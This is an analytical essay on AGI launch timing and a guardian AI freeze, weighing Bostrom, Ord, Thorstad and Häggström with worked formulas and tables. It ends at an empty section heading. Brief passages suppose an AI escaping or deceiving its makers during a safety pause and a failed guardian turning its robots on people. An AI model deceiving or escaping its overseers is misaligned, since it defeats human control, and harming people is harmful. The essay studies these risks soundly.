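To model caution, Bostrom assumes that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. In the version in the table, a life's value rises with its length to the power of 0.74, so doubling a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. Anyone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this caution delays the launch by only a little under two years and lowers the risk at launch from about 25 per cent to 21 per cent. But the exponent comes from studies of how people value ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds for a choice between dying this year and living for centuries.

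People would also disagree about the date because some have much less time left than others. Under the waiting rule, in the example with a 50 per cent risk and λ at 0.1, somebody with ten years left should launch within a month, while somebody with 60 years left should wait 13 years. The old and the sick therefore lose most from a freeze, which mainly protects the young and healthy. Poverty matters too, because people whose lives are hard have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

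Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the people most in need are mostly those who cannot wait. He gives no table for this, and the conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. Someone who thinks that 70 years is a full life and further years add little would give priority to the young and accept a much longer freeze.

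He rejects that idea, arguing that old age seems unappealing today mainly because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He notes that even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up no more than a month of their next year of life for excellent health.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom thinks the risk is more likely to fall in bursts than at a steady rate. Until researchers have AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), they have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He expects rapid progress for a few months, then slower progress as the easier problems run out.

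In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for a year, 10 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The best pause after AGI arrives is about four months if the risk today is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent and three years if it is 80 per cent. If the planner can also speed up AGI's arrival and the risk today is 50 per cent, the best course is to get AGI immediately and then pause for about four years.

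Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should develop AGI quickly, then be ready to stop briefly before putting it to full use. Under a guardian's freeze, nobody may build AGI, so nobody can study it, and safety research never gets the burst of rapid progress that he expects once AGI exists.

This is a good argument against a freeze only if the phases look as he draws them, and he chose the rates himself to make the idea concrete. Researchers must also be able to control a finished AGI while they study it. His model puts all the danger at launch, so the calculation would no longer hold if a system escaped or deceived its makers during the pause. People who want a guardian mostly fear losing control before testing is finished.

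### What the guardian's medicine would change

In all of these cases, people keep dying at or near today's rate until the launch, but a guardian could lower that rate. Goertzel's Nanny has a duty to help abolish disease and involuntary death, and even a guardian without medical duties could let medical research continue. In the formula, better medicine reduces m0, which greatly changes both the break-even risk and the best launch date.

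The next table applies the two rules above to guardians that provide or permit different amounts of medicine. This illustration assumes a starting risk of 50 per cent, λ at 0.1, no discounting, no difference in quality of life, and medicine that works from the first day.

| Average years of life left under the freeze | Break-even risk against a permanent freeze | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait | Share of today's people who die while waiting |
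|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 19% | 9.5 years | 21% |
| 80 | 94% | 10% | 15.6 years | 18% |
| 200 | 86% | 4% | 25.1 years | 12% |
| 500 | 64% | 1% | 36.8 years | 7% |
| 1,400 | 0% | Not applicable | No launch | Not applicable |

If the guardian's medicine gives people 200 years, they should wait more than twice as long as they would with 40 years, and fewer of them die in the meantime. In the last row, the guardian's medicine is as good as a superintelligence's would be, so a launch would carry risk without offering extra life, and people lose nothing by staying in the freeze permanently.

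The same assumptions give a rough estimate of what people would lose under Goertzel's full 200-year term. Suppose the risk has fallen almost to zero by the end. If people have 40 years left on average, today's population can expect about 49 years each, hardly more than if the launch never came. If they have 200 years left, they can expect about 640. Both figures are worse than the 700 years they would get by launching immediately at a 50 per cent risk. Launching at the best date would give them about 900 years in the first case and 1,200 in the second. By this measure, 200 years is too long even with excellent medicine, because most of the safety gains come in the first few decades.

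Bostrom studies the effect by letting mortality fall, when AGI arrives, to the level he expects from a successful launch. He finds smaller changes. In the scenario where AGI is available now and later safety progress is slowest, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the initial risk is 50 per cent, and from 6.3 years to 18 if it is 80 per cent. If AGI is 20 years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then, the best pause for an initial risk of 50 per cent stays at about four months, because most of the risk has gone by the time AGI arrives.

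His pauses are shorter than those in the illustration partly because he applies a 3 per cent discount rate and safety research in his scenarios eventually becomes very slow. He also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life before it, so people still gain from launching even when medicine can't improve their lives any further. Halving the discount rate lengthens the pause that starts from an 80 per cent risk to almost 34 years, though some of that increase comes from the lower rate itself. A guardian that abolished scarcity as well as disease would shrink the remaining gap in quality of life, which would favour an even longer wait.

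He doubts that better medicine will arrive quickly. New treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people, so he thinks the period around the arrival of AGI is more likely to raise death rates than to lower them, for instance through new bioweapons or war. If mortality doubled, the 6.3-year pause for an 80 per cent risk would shrink to 2.6 years. These doubts apply much less to a guardian, which would have decades to run trials and would be there to prevent the wars and bioweapons. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace", which is very like what Goertzel promised.

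Work on economic growth also suggests that medicine matters more than money here. In Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner will tolerate a much higher total risk if the AI also reduces mortality. This is probably because, as Hall and Jones found in earlier work, people value another purchase less as they grow richer, while another year of life keeps its value. By the same logic, if a guardian already provided the medicine, a superintelligence would have mostly extra wealth to offer, and people who were already comfortable would have little reason to risk their lives for it.

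What people would lose under a freeze varies greatly between guardians. Tegmark's gatekeeper would leave people to look for cures themselves. The worst case is a cautious guardian that bans biology along with AI because both are dangerous. It would forbid the research most likely to lower the mortality rate (m0), keeping it near its present level.

### Does counting only the living make sense?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström attacks the whole approach of Bostrom's paper. Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI and counts Bostrom among his main influences. He reads the paper as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He accepts that an aligned superintelligence could probably extend life radically, but he objects to what the calculation leaves out.

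Bostrom's largest omission is future generations. Häggström finds this striking because Bostrom is known for stressing the far future. He thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally, and that scholars are responsible for which question they choose to study first.

Bostrom says in a footnote to the paper that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the model, a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as bad as the certain death of half the population. But the second outcome would leave four billion people to carry on, while the first might leave nobody.

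Bostrom did not answer Häggström in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he answered other readers who made similar points. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a sounder view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments give little weight to people who might live in future millennia. A commenter replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone alive became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died, although this infertility would not count as a loss in Bostrom's model.

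Even a little concern for later generations changes the results. One reader of the post rebuilt the basic model and asked what would happen if people gave up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come after. With a 20 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, and people can still expect about 1,000 years of life. Every launch in the basic model comes at least four years later. The 10 per cent figure is arbitrary, and the sacrifice achieves nothing where safety is not improving. But the exercise shows that the case for hurrying is weak wherever the living lose little by waiting and the delay makes the launch much safer.

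Häggström also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live but leaves out most of what they want. He suspects that an ordinary person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth a chance of living to 1,000, would call the question mad rather than answer 95 per cent, 20 or even 1. He regards the reply that people are confused about their own interests as a kind of paternalism that could get everybody killed.

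The paper does consider one such preference, concern for family. Grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and Bostrom expects the two to roughly cancel out. When the commenter Jan Kulveit raised a wider set of wishes on the forum, including the wish that the world should not end, Bostrom agreed that people have them. But he said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had put off and might never write. That is a large gap in a model of what people stand to lose, since many would presumably count the end of humanity as a loss to themselves.

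Häggström also asks who gets to decide on a launch. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a total ban, but that a launch should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people. He calls Bostrom's silence on consent "shockingly elitist". On the forum, Kulveit similarly complained that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that one can study the effects of a choice without saying who should make it, just as a doctor can set out the odds for a patient who then decides. He also writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including by becoming permanent.

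Bostrom's reply is fair as a defence of the calculation, but it doesn't answer the demand for consent, which applies to a freeze as well as to a launch. A guardian that halted AI research for 200 years would also make an irreversible choice for everyone who died in the meantime. Some of them would have taken the gamble if asked, and the waiting rule suggests that many of those would be the oldest and the most ill. Goertzel's sixth goal, the inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose, gives people something like a veto over the Nanny's actions, but it would not help a dying minority who wanted the research to go ahead.

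## How much does delay cost the long-run future?

Häggström complained that Bostrom's calculation left out future generations. Bostrom had included them in a calculation 23 years earlier, which counted future people as much as living ones, whom they vastly outnumber. That calculation leads to a very different conclusion about a freeze, which would lose almost none of the future's value if it lasted two centuries but almost all of it if it never ended.

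### Bostrom's count of lost lives

Stars are constantly giving off energy that no one uses. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, treats this as a loss, because an advanced civilisation could have used the energy to support worthwhile lives. He estimates the loss for only a small part of the universe, the Virgo Supercluster, which is the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, because he is less confident that more distant regions will still be empty when people get there.

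The main estimate assumes that such a civilisation could run human minds on computers:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars, and a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second.
2. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations a second or fewer. Each star could therefore run 10^25 minds at once, and the whole supercluster could run 10^38.
3. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10^29 lives a second.

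For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom supposes instead that ten billion biological humans could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose over 10^13 lives, more than a thousand times Earth's present population. He sets aside a much higher estimate, 10^46 lives a century, because it assumes that people could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

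### Why he concludes for safety over speed

Bostrom considers and rejects the argument that these figures call for haste, because haste could raise the risk of never reaching the stars. The argument is that reaching them one second sooner would do more good than almost anything else a person could achieve.

Suppose that the resources stay usable for a billion years and yield value at a steady rate. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1 per cent of the total value. One extra percentage point of existential risk also loses 1 per cent, on average. Bostrom puts the lifespan of galaxies in the billions of years, so he concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

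On the main estimate in Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste," a 200-year freeze would lose about 2 × 10^38 potential lives. Adding one percentage point of existential risk would lose 10^43 in expectation, or 50,000 times as many. Anyone concerned about the lives lost to delay therefore has a much stronger reason to be concerned about existential risk.

Bostrom coined "astronomical waste" for the loss from starting late, but many writers use it for the loss from never starting. The EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* points this out and suggests calling the second loss "astronomical stakes". A temporary freeze causes only the first loss, while a permanent one could cause the second.

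### How quickly does the universe slip out of reach?

Delay also shrinks the part of the universe we could reach. The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so some galaxies that a spacecraft could reach if it left today will be out of reach for one that leaves next year. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, calculates how fast this happens. He calls everything that we could still influence the "affectable universe", a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years that contains about 20 billion galaxies.

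The sphere's radius shrinks by about one light year every year, on a scale that leaves out the expansion of space. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the sphere loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. The first row of the table applies his yearly rate to Goertzel's 200-year term, and the other rows are Ord's own figures.

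| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.000004% (about 600 galaxies) |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but about 55 galaxies |

The proportions are much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2 per cent of the speed of light or faster. They assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that this is not settled science.

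He sees no reason to rush, because a year's delay would be worth it if it improved the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch or the quality of the resulting civilisation by just one part in 5 billion. Ord (2020) makes the same point in *The precipice* against a "grand strategy of haste".

The EA Forum's entry cites an even lower rate of loss, about one part in 10 billion a year, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The universe is roughly 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if it were now losing value much faster than that. At this rate, a decade of delay loses about a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth in expectation. A 200-year freeze would therefore lose between 2 parts in 100 million and 2 parts in 10 million, depending on whether one uses Christiano's rate,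 Ord's or the assumption of a billion usable years.

### When stagnation counts as a catastrophe

None of this justifies a permanent freeze. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines permanent stagnation as a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. This could happen if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, kept recovering and collapsing forever, or levelled off far below what was possible. A guardian that never lifted a broad ban would cause the last of these.

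Bostrom would call that world an existential catastrophe even if its people were healthy, comfortable and content, because of everything they and their descendants would never get to do.

In *The precipice*, Ord describes a grimmer possibility, an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives but remains stuck in a terrible form. He distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants but nobody can escape, those that a small group imposes on the rest, and those that most people want because they are mistaken about what is good. A guardian could sustain any of these. Its machinery might go on enforcing a ban that everyone had come to hate, or people who had grown up under the ban might see nothing wrong with it. But a permanent freeze need not be a dystopia. Tegmark's gatekeeper interferes as little as possible, and the main loss is the future that it rules out.

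### What chance of a permanent freeze is acceptable?

Under the 2003 argument, then, a very long freeze is tolerable only if it eventually ends. Nobody setting up a guardian could be sure that it would end, so they would have to decide how large a chance of a permanent freeze they should accept.

Without a guardian, the chance of a full future is 1 − R. With one, the expected share of a full future is

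(1 − q)(1 − r)(1 − D/L)

The terms are as follows:

- R is the risk of existential catastrophe if research goes ahead without a guardian.
- q is the chance that the freeze never ends.
- r is the risk of existential catastrophe when the freeze ends and research resumes.
- D is the length of the freeze if it does end.
- L is the span over which the resources of space remain usable.

The three brackets multiply because the freeze has to end, the release has to go well, and the future that follows is slightly smaller than it would have been. The guardian is worth having if this product is greater than 1 − R, so the break-even chance of permanence is

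q = 1 − (1 − R)/[(1 − r)(1 − D/L)]

Suppose that R, the risk of going ahead now, is 20 per cent, which is close to Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe by 2100. Suppose also that waiting reduces the risk to 5 per cent and that the freeze lasts 200 years out of a usable billion. The fraction of the future lost to delay, D/L, is then 2 parts in 10 million, which is too small to affect the answer. The break-even value of q, the probability that the freeze becomes permanent, is 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16 per cent. If q is higher than that, humanity would do better to take the 20 per cent risk now.

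The next table gives the break-even chance for other risks, again with a 200-year freeze.

| Risk without a guardian (R) | 1% risk on release | 5% risk on release | 10% risk on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| 20% | 19% | 16% | 11% |
| 50% | 49% | 47% | 44% |

The acceptable chance of a permanent halt can never exceed R, the risk from unrestricted research. Someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent should therefore reject any guardian with more than a 10 per cent chance of never lifting the halt, however safe research would be if the halt were lifted. If they put the risk at 50 per cent, they could accept a guardian with almost a 50 per cent chance of being permanent.

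The length of the freeze matters far less than whether it ends. With the original numbers, a freeze that was certain to end could last 158 million years before it did more harm than good. Raising q by one percentage point does as much damage as 10 million years of delay. By this reckoning, a designer should make the freeze several centuries longer if that would make it slightly more likely to end. The design features that affect the chance of a permanent freeze therefore matter much more than Goertzel's choice of 200 years.

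The formula favours the guardian by assuming that it works when its makers switch it on. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a faulty guardian would destroy humanity's future, the break-even q would fall from 16 per cent to about 11 per cent. The formula also assumes that no other catastrophe strikes during the freeze.

### Is a permanent freeze really worth almost nothing?

The 16 per cent also depends on treating a permanent freeze as worth nothing at all. Nobody needs to believe that life under it would be worthless, only that it would be worth very little in comparison with a full future. To relax this assumption, let s be the value of a permanent freeze as a share of a full future. The guardian's side of the comparison gains an extra term, qs, and if the tiny cost of delay is left out, the break-even chance becomes

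q = (R − r)/(1 − r − s)

If s is 10 per cent, the break-even chance of a permanent freeze, q, rises only from 16 to 18 per cent. If s is 50 per cent, it rises to 33 per cent, and if s is 80 per cent, the guardian is worth having even if the freeze is certain to be permanent. A dystopia worse than no future would make s negative. If s is minus 50 per cent, the break-even q falls to 10 per cent.

The value of s depends partly on what the guardian forbids. Suppose it banned advanced AI permanently but let people settle the Virgo Supercluster in person. On Bostrom's estimates, 10^23 people would live there at any time instead of 10^38 computer-based minds, so s would be about 10^-15 if both kinds of life count equally. Whether the ban would be a catastrophe could therefore depend on whether computers can have experiences. If they cannot, a future with 10^38 conscious minds was never possible,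 and the ban might lose rather little.

The answer also changes if people never leave the Earth. In a deliberately modest scenario from Bostrom's 2013 paper, which Thorstad reconstructs in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That makes about 10^16 lives of a century each. Extinction would prevent all of them, but the same number of people could live under the guardian, so a permanent freeze might reduce only the quality of those lives. The case against a permanent freeze therefore depends much more than the case against extinction on people settling space or on life on Earth greatly improving.

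Bostrom's argument also depends on value adding up across people, so that a good life counts for no less because many others exist. He says he can relax this assumption. If diversity is part of what matters, for instance, each extra billion people may add less of it than the last, but his conclusion survives as long as some significant part of value keeps growing with population. That is true if the growing part is large. Someone who thought one flourishing planet already achieved most of what is worth achieving would put s near the top of the range and have little objection to a comfortable permanent freeze.

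Markus Bredberg's forum essay *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste* (2023) challenges the assumption that future lives will be good. Bredberg argues that people can thrive only in particular conditions and have always been better at inventing tools than at using them wisely, so nobody can predict how well people will live in the distant future. Bostrom would presumably answer, as he does in his paper, that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could also provide at least minimally decent lives. But such a civilisation might not choose to do so. Bredberg's doubt weakens both the case for hurrying and the case against stopping, and his remedy, an "ethically aligned and extremely knowledgeable panel or algorithm", seems very similar to a guardian.

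### Discounting and people who do not exist yet

The loss from delay is tiny only if a life in the far future counts as much as one now. If people discount the future at a constant 1 per cent a year, benefits that start 200 years late keep 14 per cent of their original value. A 200-year freeze then loses 86 per cent of the future's value, compared with 2 parts in 10 million without discounting. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify about one year of delay, rather than 10 million.

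Even very low rates make a large difference. In the 20 per cent example, the freeze does more harm than good at any rate above roughly 0.09 per cent a year, even if the freeze is certain to end. This leaves out the value of life during the freeze, which is negligible compared with the value of a full future unless the discount rate is high enough to make that small too.

Bostrom writes that "some degree" of discounting would not change his conclusion that delay is enormously wasteful. He is right, because 10^29 lives lost per second would remain a huge loss even after heavy discounting. Discounting is a much bigger problem for his preference for safety over speed, which relies on a century of delay costing only a tiny fraction of the future's total value.

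Most philosophers who write about this would reject the discount rather than the argument, since they see no reason why a life should matter less merely because it comes later. Utilitarians commonly agree. Bostrom adds that utilitarians may have to make exceptions, because actions with infinitely many consequences cause trouble for any theory that weighs all consequences equally.

Person-affecting views undermine the calculation more, because they remove most of the people in it. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom estimates that if nobody alive today will live to use the resources of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each existing person. That is a huge disaster, but he thinks it is in the same broad range as poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live that long, they stand to gain an enormous amount, and Bostrom thinks it would be unwarranted to put the chance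 of that below about 1 per cent. Someone with this view then faces the trade-off between safety and speed that he quantified in 2026.

On this view, it also matters little whether a freeze is long or permanent. Without much better medicine, everyone now alive would be dead long before a 200-year freeze ended, so whether it ended would make little difference to them. The freeze wouldn't count as harming most of the people born under it, either. As Bostrom notes, almost any large change in events leads different couples to have different children, so most of these people would never have existed without the freeze.

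In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad lists several other ways to resist arguments from the size of the future, including aversion to risk and a refusal to let tiny chances of vast benefits dominate a decision. He thinks most of them are hard to defend if the future really is astronomically large. But neutrality, the view that creating happy people is not valuable in itself, might succeed however large the future is. His own strategy is to accept that future lives count in full and question how many there will be.

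### How long will the future last?

The break-even formula treats the release from the freeze as the last great danger that humanity ever faces. If new dangers keep arriving, the future will probably be much shorter than a billion years. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) shows how much shorter with a simple model. Suppose that each century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, h. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − h)^i, and adding up the value of all future centuries gives

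v(1 − h)/h

The whole future is worth only four centuries if h is 20 per cent, but almost a thousand centuries if h is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody removes all the risk from this century but none from later ones. The value of the future rises from v(1 − h)/h to v/h, a gain of exactly v, or one extra century, whether the risk was high or low to begin with. Thorstad points out that this is awkward for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Their position is somewhat stronger if the value of each century grows. But even if it grew with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth this century would be worth about 60 of today's centuries.

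A continuing risk leaves the 16 per cent unchanged if it is the same after a freeze as it would have been without one, because it shrinks both sides of the comparison equally. But it also undermines the assumption that a permanent freeze is worth almost nothing compared with a free future. If a free civilisation can expect only four more centuries, a guardian that kept people safe in lives half as good would produce as much value in eight centuries, and more after that. On these pessimistic numbers, a safe permanent freeze could be the best future available.

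Thorstad does not draw this conclusion. In a footnote, he mentions that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity that could manage existential risks. Such an entity would be very similar to a guardian, but he leaves the possibility aside as too large a subject for the paper.

Thorstad mainly argues against the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He agrees that this could make reducing risk enormously valuable again, provided that the dangerous period is short. If it lasts two centuries with a risk of 20 per cent in each, and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If it lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before it reaches safety.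 Thorstad is not convinced by arguments that growing wisdom, growing wealth or settlements in space would bring the risk down far enough and soon enough.

The level of safety required is extreme. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad calculates that even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving another billion years requires the risk to stay below about two in a million per century. A 95 per cent chance requires a risk of about five in a billion.

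The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that extinction risk may be much lower than Thorstad's examples suggest. The economist Nicholas Stern used a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which implies an average future of 1,000 years. Yew-Kwang Ng, also an economist, thinks this is at least ten times too high, and a tenth of Stern's rate implies an average of 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.018 per cent a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. The essay also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

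The same averaging restores much of Bostrom's argument. If there is a nine in ten chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent a century and a one in ten chance that it falls to practically nothing, the future lasts about 100 million years on average, and nearly all of that comes from the safe case. A permanent freeze would again forfeit a vast future. But if the chance of the safe case is only one in a million, the average is about 1,400 years, and a comfortable permanent freeze could easily be worth more.

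The chance of the safe case may depend on how the freeze ends. Goertzel's Nanny is supposed to hand control to a more intelligent AI, which could keep suppressing new dangers while letting research resume. A guardian that retired without a successor would leave people to keep the risk down by themselves for as long as they hoped to survive.

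## Does standing still keep humanity safe?

A freeze postpones the danger of launching a superintelligence, but other dangers continue, and a longer freeze leaves more time for them to occur. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid impact is more likely in the next thousand years than in the next ten. Step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, as humanity would by launching a superintelligence, and people face it once, however long they wait. Ord calls this transition risk in *The Precipice*.

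The economist Li Gan applies the distinction to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A pause removes the hazard of training stronger models while it lasts, but existing models stay in use and could do harm at any time. If developers only slow down, they eventually take the same risky steps, and everyone is exposed to the existing models for longer.

### What a freeze leaves in place

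Under a guardian's freeze, humanity would still face several state risks:

- Natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and new diseases.
- War with existing weapons, above all nuclear weapons.
- Pandemics that somebody engineers with methods biologists published before the freeze.
- The failure of the guardian itself, through a fault, sabotage or a bad decision.

Natural hazards are probably the smallest of these. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate how large the natural risk could be without listing the hazards, since any list might miss some. They base the estimate on how long *Homo sapiens* has survived, which is at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, a species has a 10 per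 cent chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, its chance is less than one in a million. The true yearly risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

This reasoning could be misleading, because only a species that has survived can look back at its record. Perhaps extinction is common and our ancestors were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. In their simplest model, correcting for survival bias less than doubles the limits on the extinction rate, even if science would normally take billions of years to appear. The correction is small because, if extinction were common, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so early and would look back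 on a short record.

The correction is large only if science could hardly ever arise much sooner than it did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe. Other evidence also fits their limits. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across, for instance, strike about once in 6 million years. Large volcanic eruptions happen once every 17,000 years by one estimate, more often than the limits would allow if each one killed everybody. But people survived a very severe eruption 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

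At the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year, natural hazards have about a 0.2 per cent chance of ending humanity during a 200-year freeze, and a 1.1 per cent chance over 1,000 years. These risks are too small to be a strong reason for ending a freeze early.

The limits do not cover dangers that earlier people never faced. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their highest limit. Modern conditions can also make natural hazards worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

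Nobody has a comparable record for these man-made risks. The common figure of 0.1 per cent a year, which Stern used in his work on climate change, is an assumption. It may be too high if superintelligence is banned, or too low if engineering a virus keeps getting easier.

### How long should humanity wait?

A guardian's designers could choose the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would remove the background risk by protecting people from other catastrophes. As in the rule for life expectancy, p is the chance that a launch today ends in catastrophe and λ is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, but m is now the yearly background risk of existential catastrophe. Putting off the launch by a short time dt has two effects on the chance of survival:

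- The risk at launch falls by λp·dt, so the chance of survival rises by that amount.
- A catastrophe may strike before the launch, with probability m·dt, and destroy a 1 − p chance of success. This subtracts m(1 − p)·dt.

Waiting helps as long as λp is greater than m(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > m/(m + λ)

The best time to launch is when p has fallen to the value on the right. If m is 0.1 per cent and λ is 10 per cent, that value is about 1 per cent, and a risk that starts at 50 per cent takes about 39 years to reach it. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that has the same trade-off. The life-expectancy rule gave a wait of only 9.5 years from the same starting point. The wait is longer here because a person is much more likely to die in any given year than humanity is to die out.

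The next table applies the rule to other values, again with a starting risk of 50 per cent.

| Yearly background risk (m) | Risk at launch if safety improves 10% a year | Best wait | Risk at launch if safety improves 1% a year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 17 years | 50% | No wait |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 9% | 170 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years | 1% | 392 years |
| 1 in 87,000 (natural hazards only) | 0.01% | 84 years | 0.1% | 608 years |

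Goertzel's 200-year term is close to the best wait if the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety research is slow. If safety research is fast, 200 years is much too long, though still safer than launching immediately. For example, if the background risk (m) is 0.1 per cent a year and safety research reduces the launch risk by 10 per cent a year (λ), humanity has a 95 per cent chance of survival if it launches after 39 years, 82 per cent after 200 years and 50 per cent if it launches now.

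Under the rule, waiting forever is best only if the background risk is zero. With any constant risk above zero, humanity will eventually suffer a catastrophe if it never launches, so at some point launching becomes the better choice. If safety research stops, λ is zero and the threshold rises to 100 per cent. Waiting then gains nothing, so it is best to launch immediately unless launching is certain to cause a catastrophe.

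That conclusion follows only if nothing matters except surviving indefinitely, and it would be hard to accept if the launch risk were 90 per cent. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a civilisation that never launched would last 1,000 years on average. Anyone who valued those centuries for their own sake could reasonably refuse to launch.

### How often can a guardian fail?

A guardian might prevent wars and pandemics, but it also brings a state risk of its own. Gan explains that if a yearly hazard adds up to H over some period, the chance of the event in that period is 1 − e^(−H). If the guardian has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, H is 0.2 over 200 years and the chance of failure is 18 per cent. Over 1,000 years, H is 1 and the chance is 63 per cent. Keeping the chance of failure over 200 years below 1 per cent would require a yearly rate below about 1 in 20,000.

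Showing that a guardian was this reliable would be extremely difficult. The method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply to human survival also works for machines, but a new machine has a very short record. Two centuries without a failure would give moderate confidence only that the yearly failure rate was below about 1.2 per cent. Reaching the same confidence in a rate below 0.1 per cent would take 2,300 years without a failure. The designers would therefore have to rely on tests, backup systems and an understanding of how the guardian worked.

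The failure rate could also change, falling in the early years as engineers fix faults and rising later if people's tools improve faster than the guardian does. Assuming a constant rate would then overstate the danger in the middle of the freeze and understate it near the end.

How much harm a failure does depends on its type. A guardian that turned its robots on people could end humanity, while one that simply switched off would leave people alive to face the dangers it had been holding back. If every failure were fatal, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent a year would affect the best launch date as much as a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. With safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the best wait would again be about 39 years. If failure instead only set off a rushed launch with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, and natural hazards were the only other danger, the best wait would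 be about 46 years. This assumes that a rushed launch is equally dangerous whenever it happens, but it might become more dangerous the longer the freeze lasts.

### What builds up behind the ban

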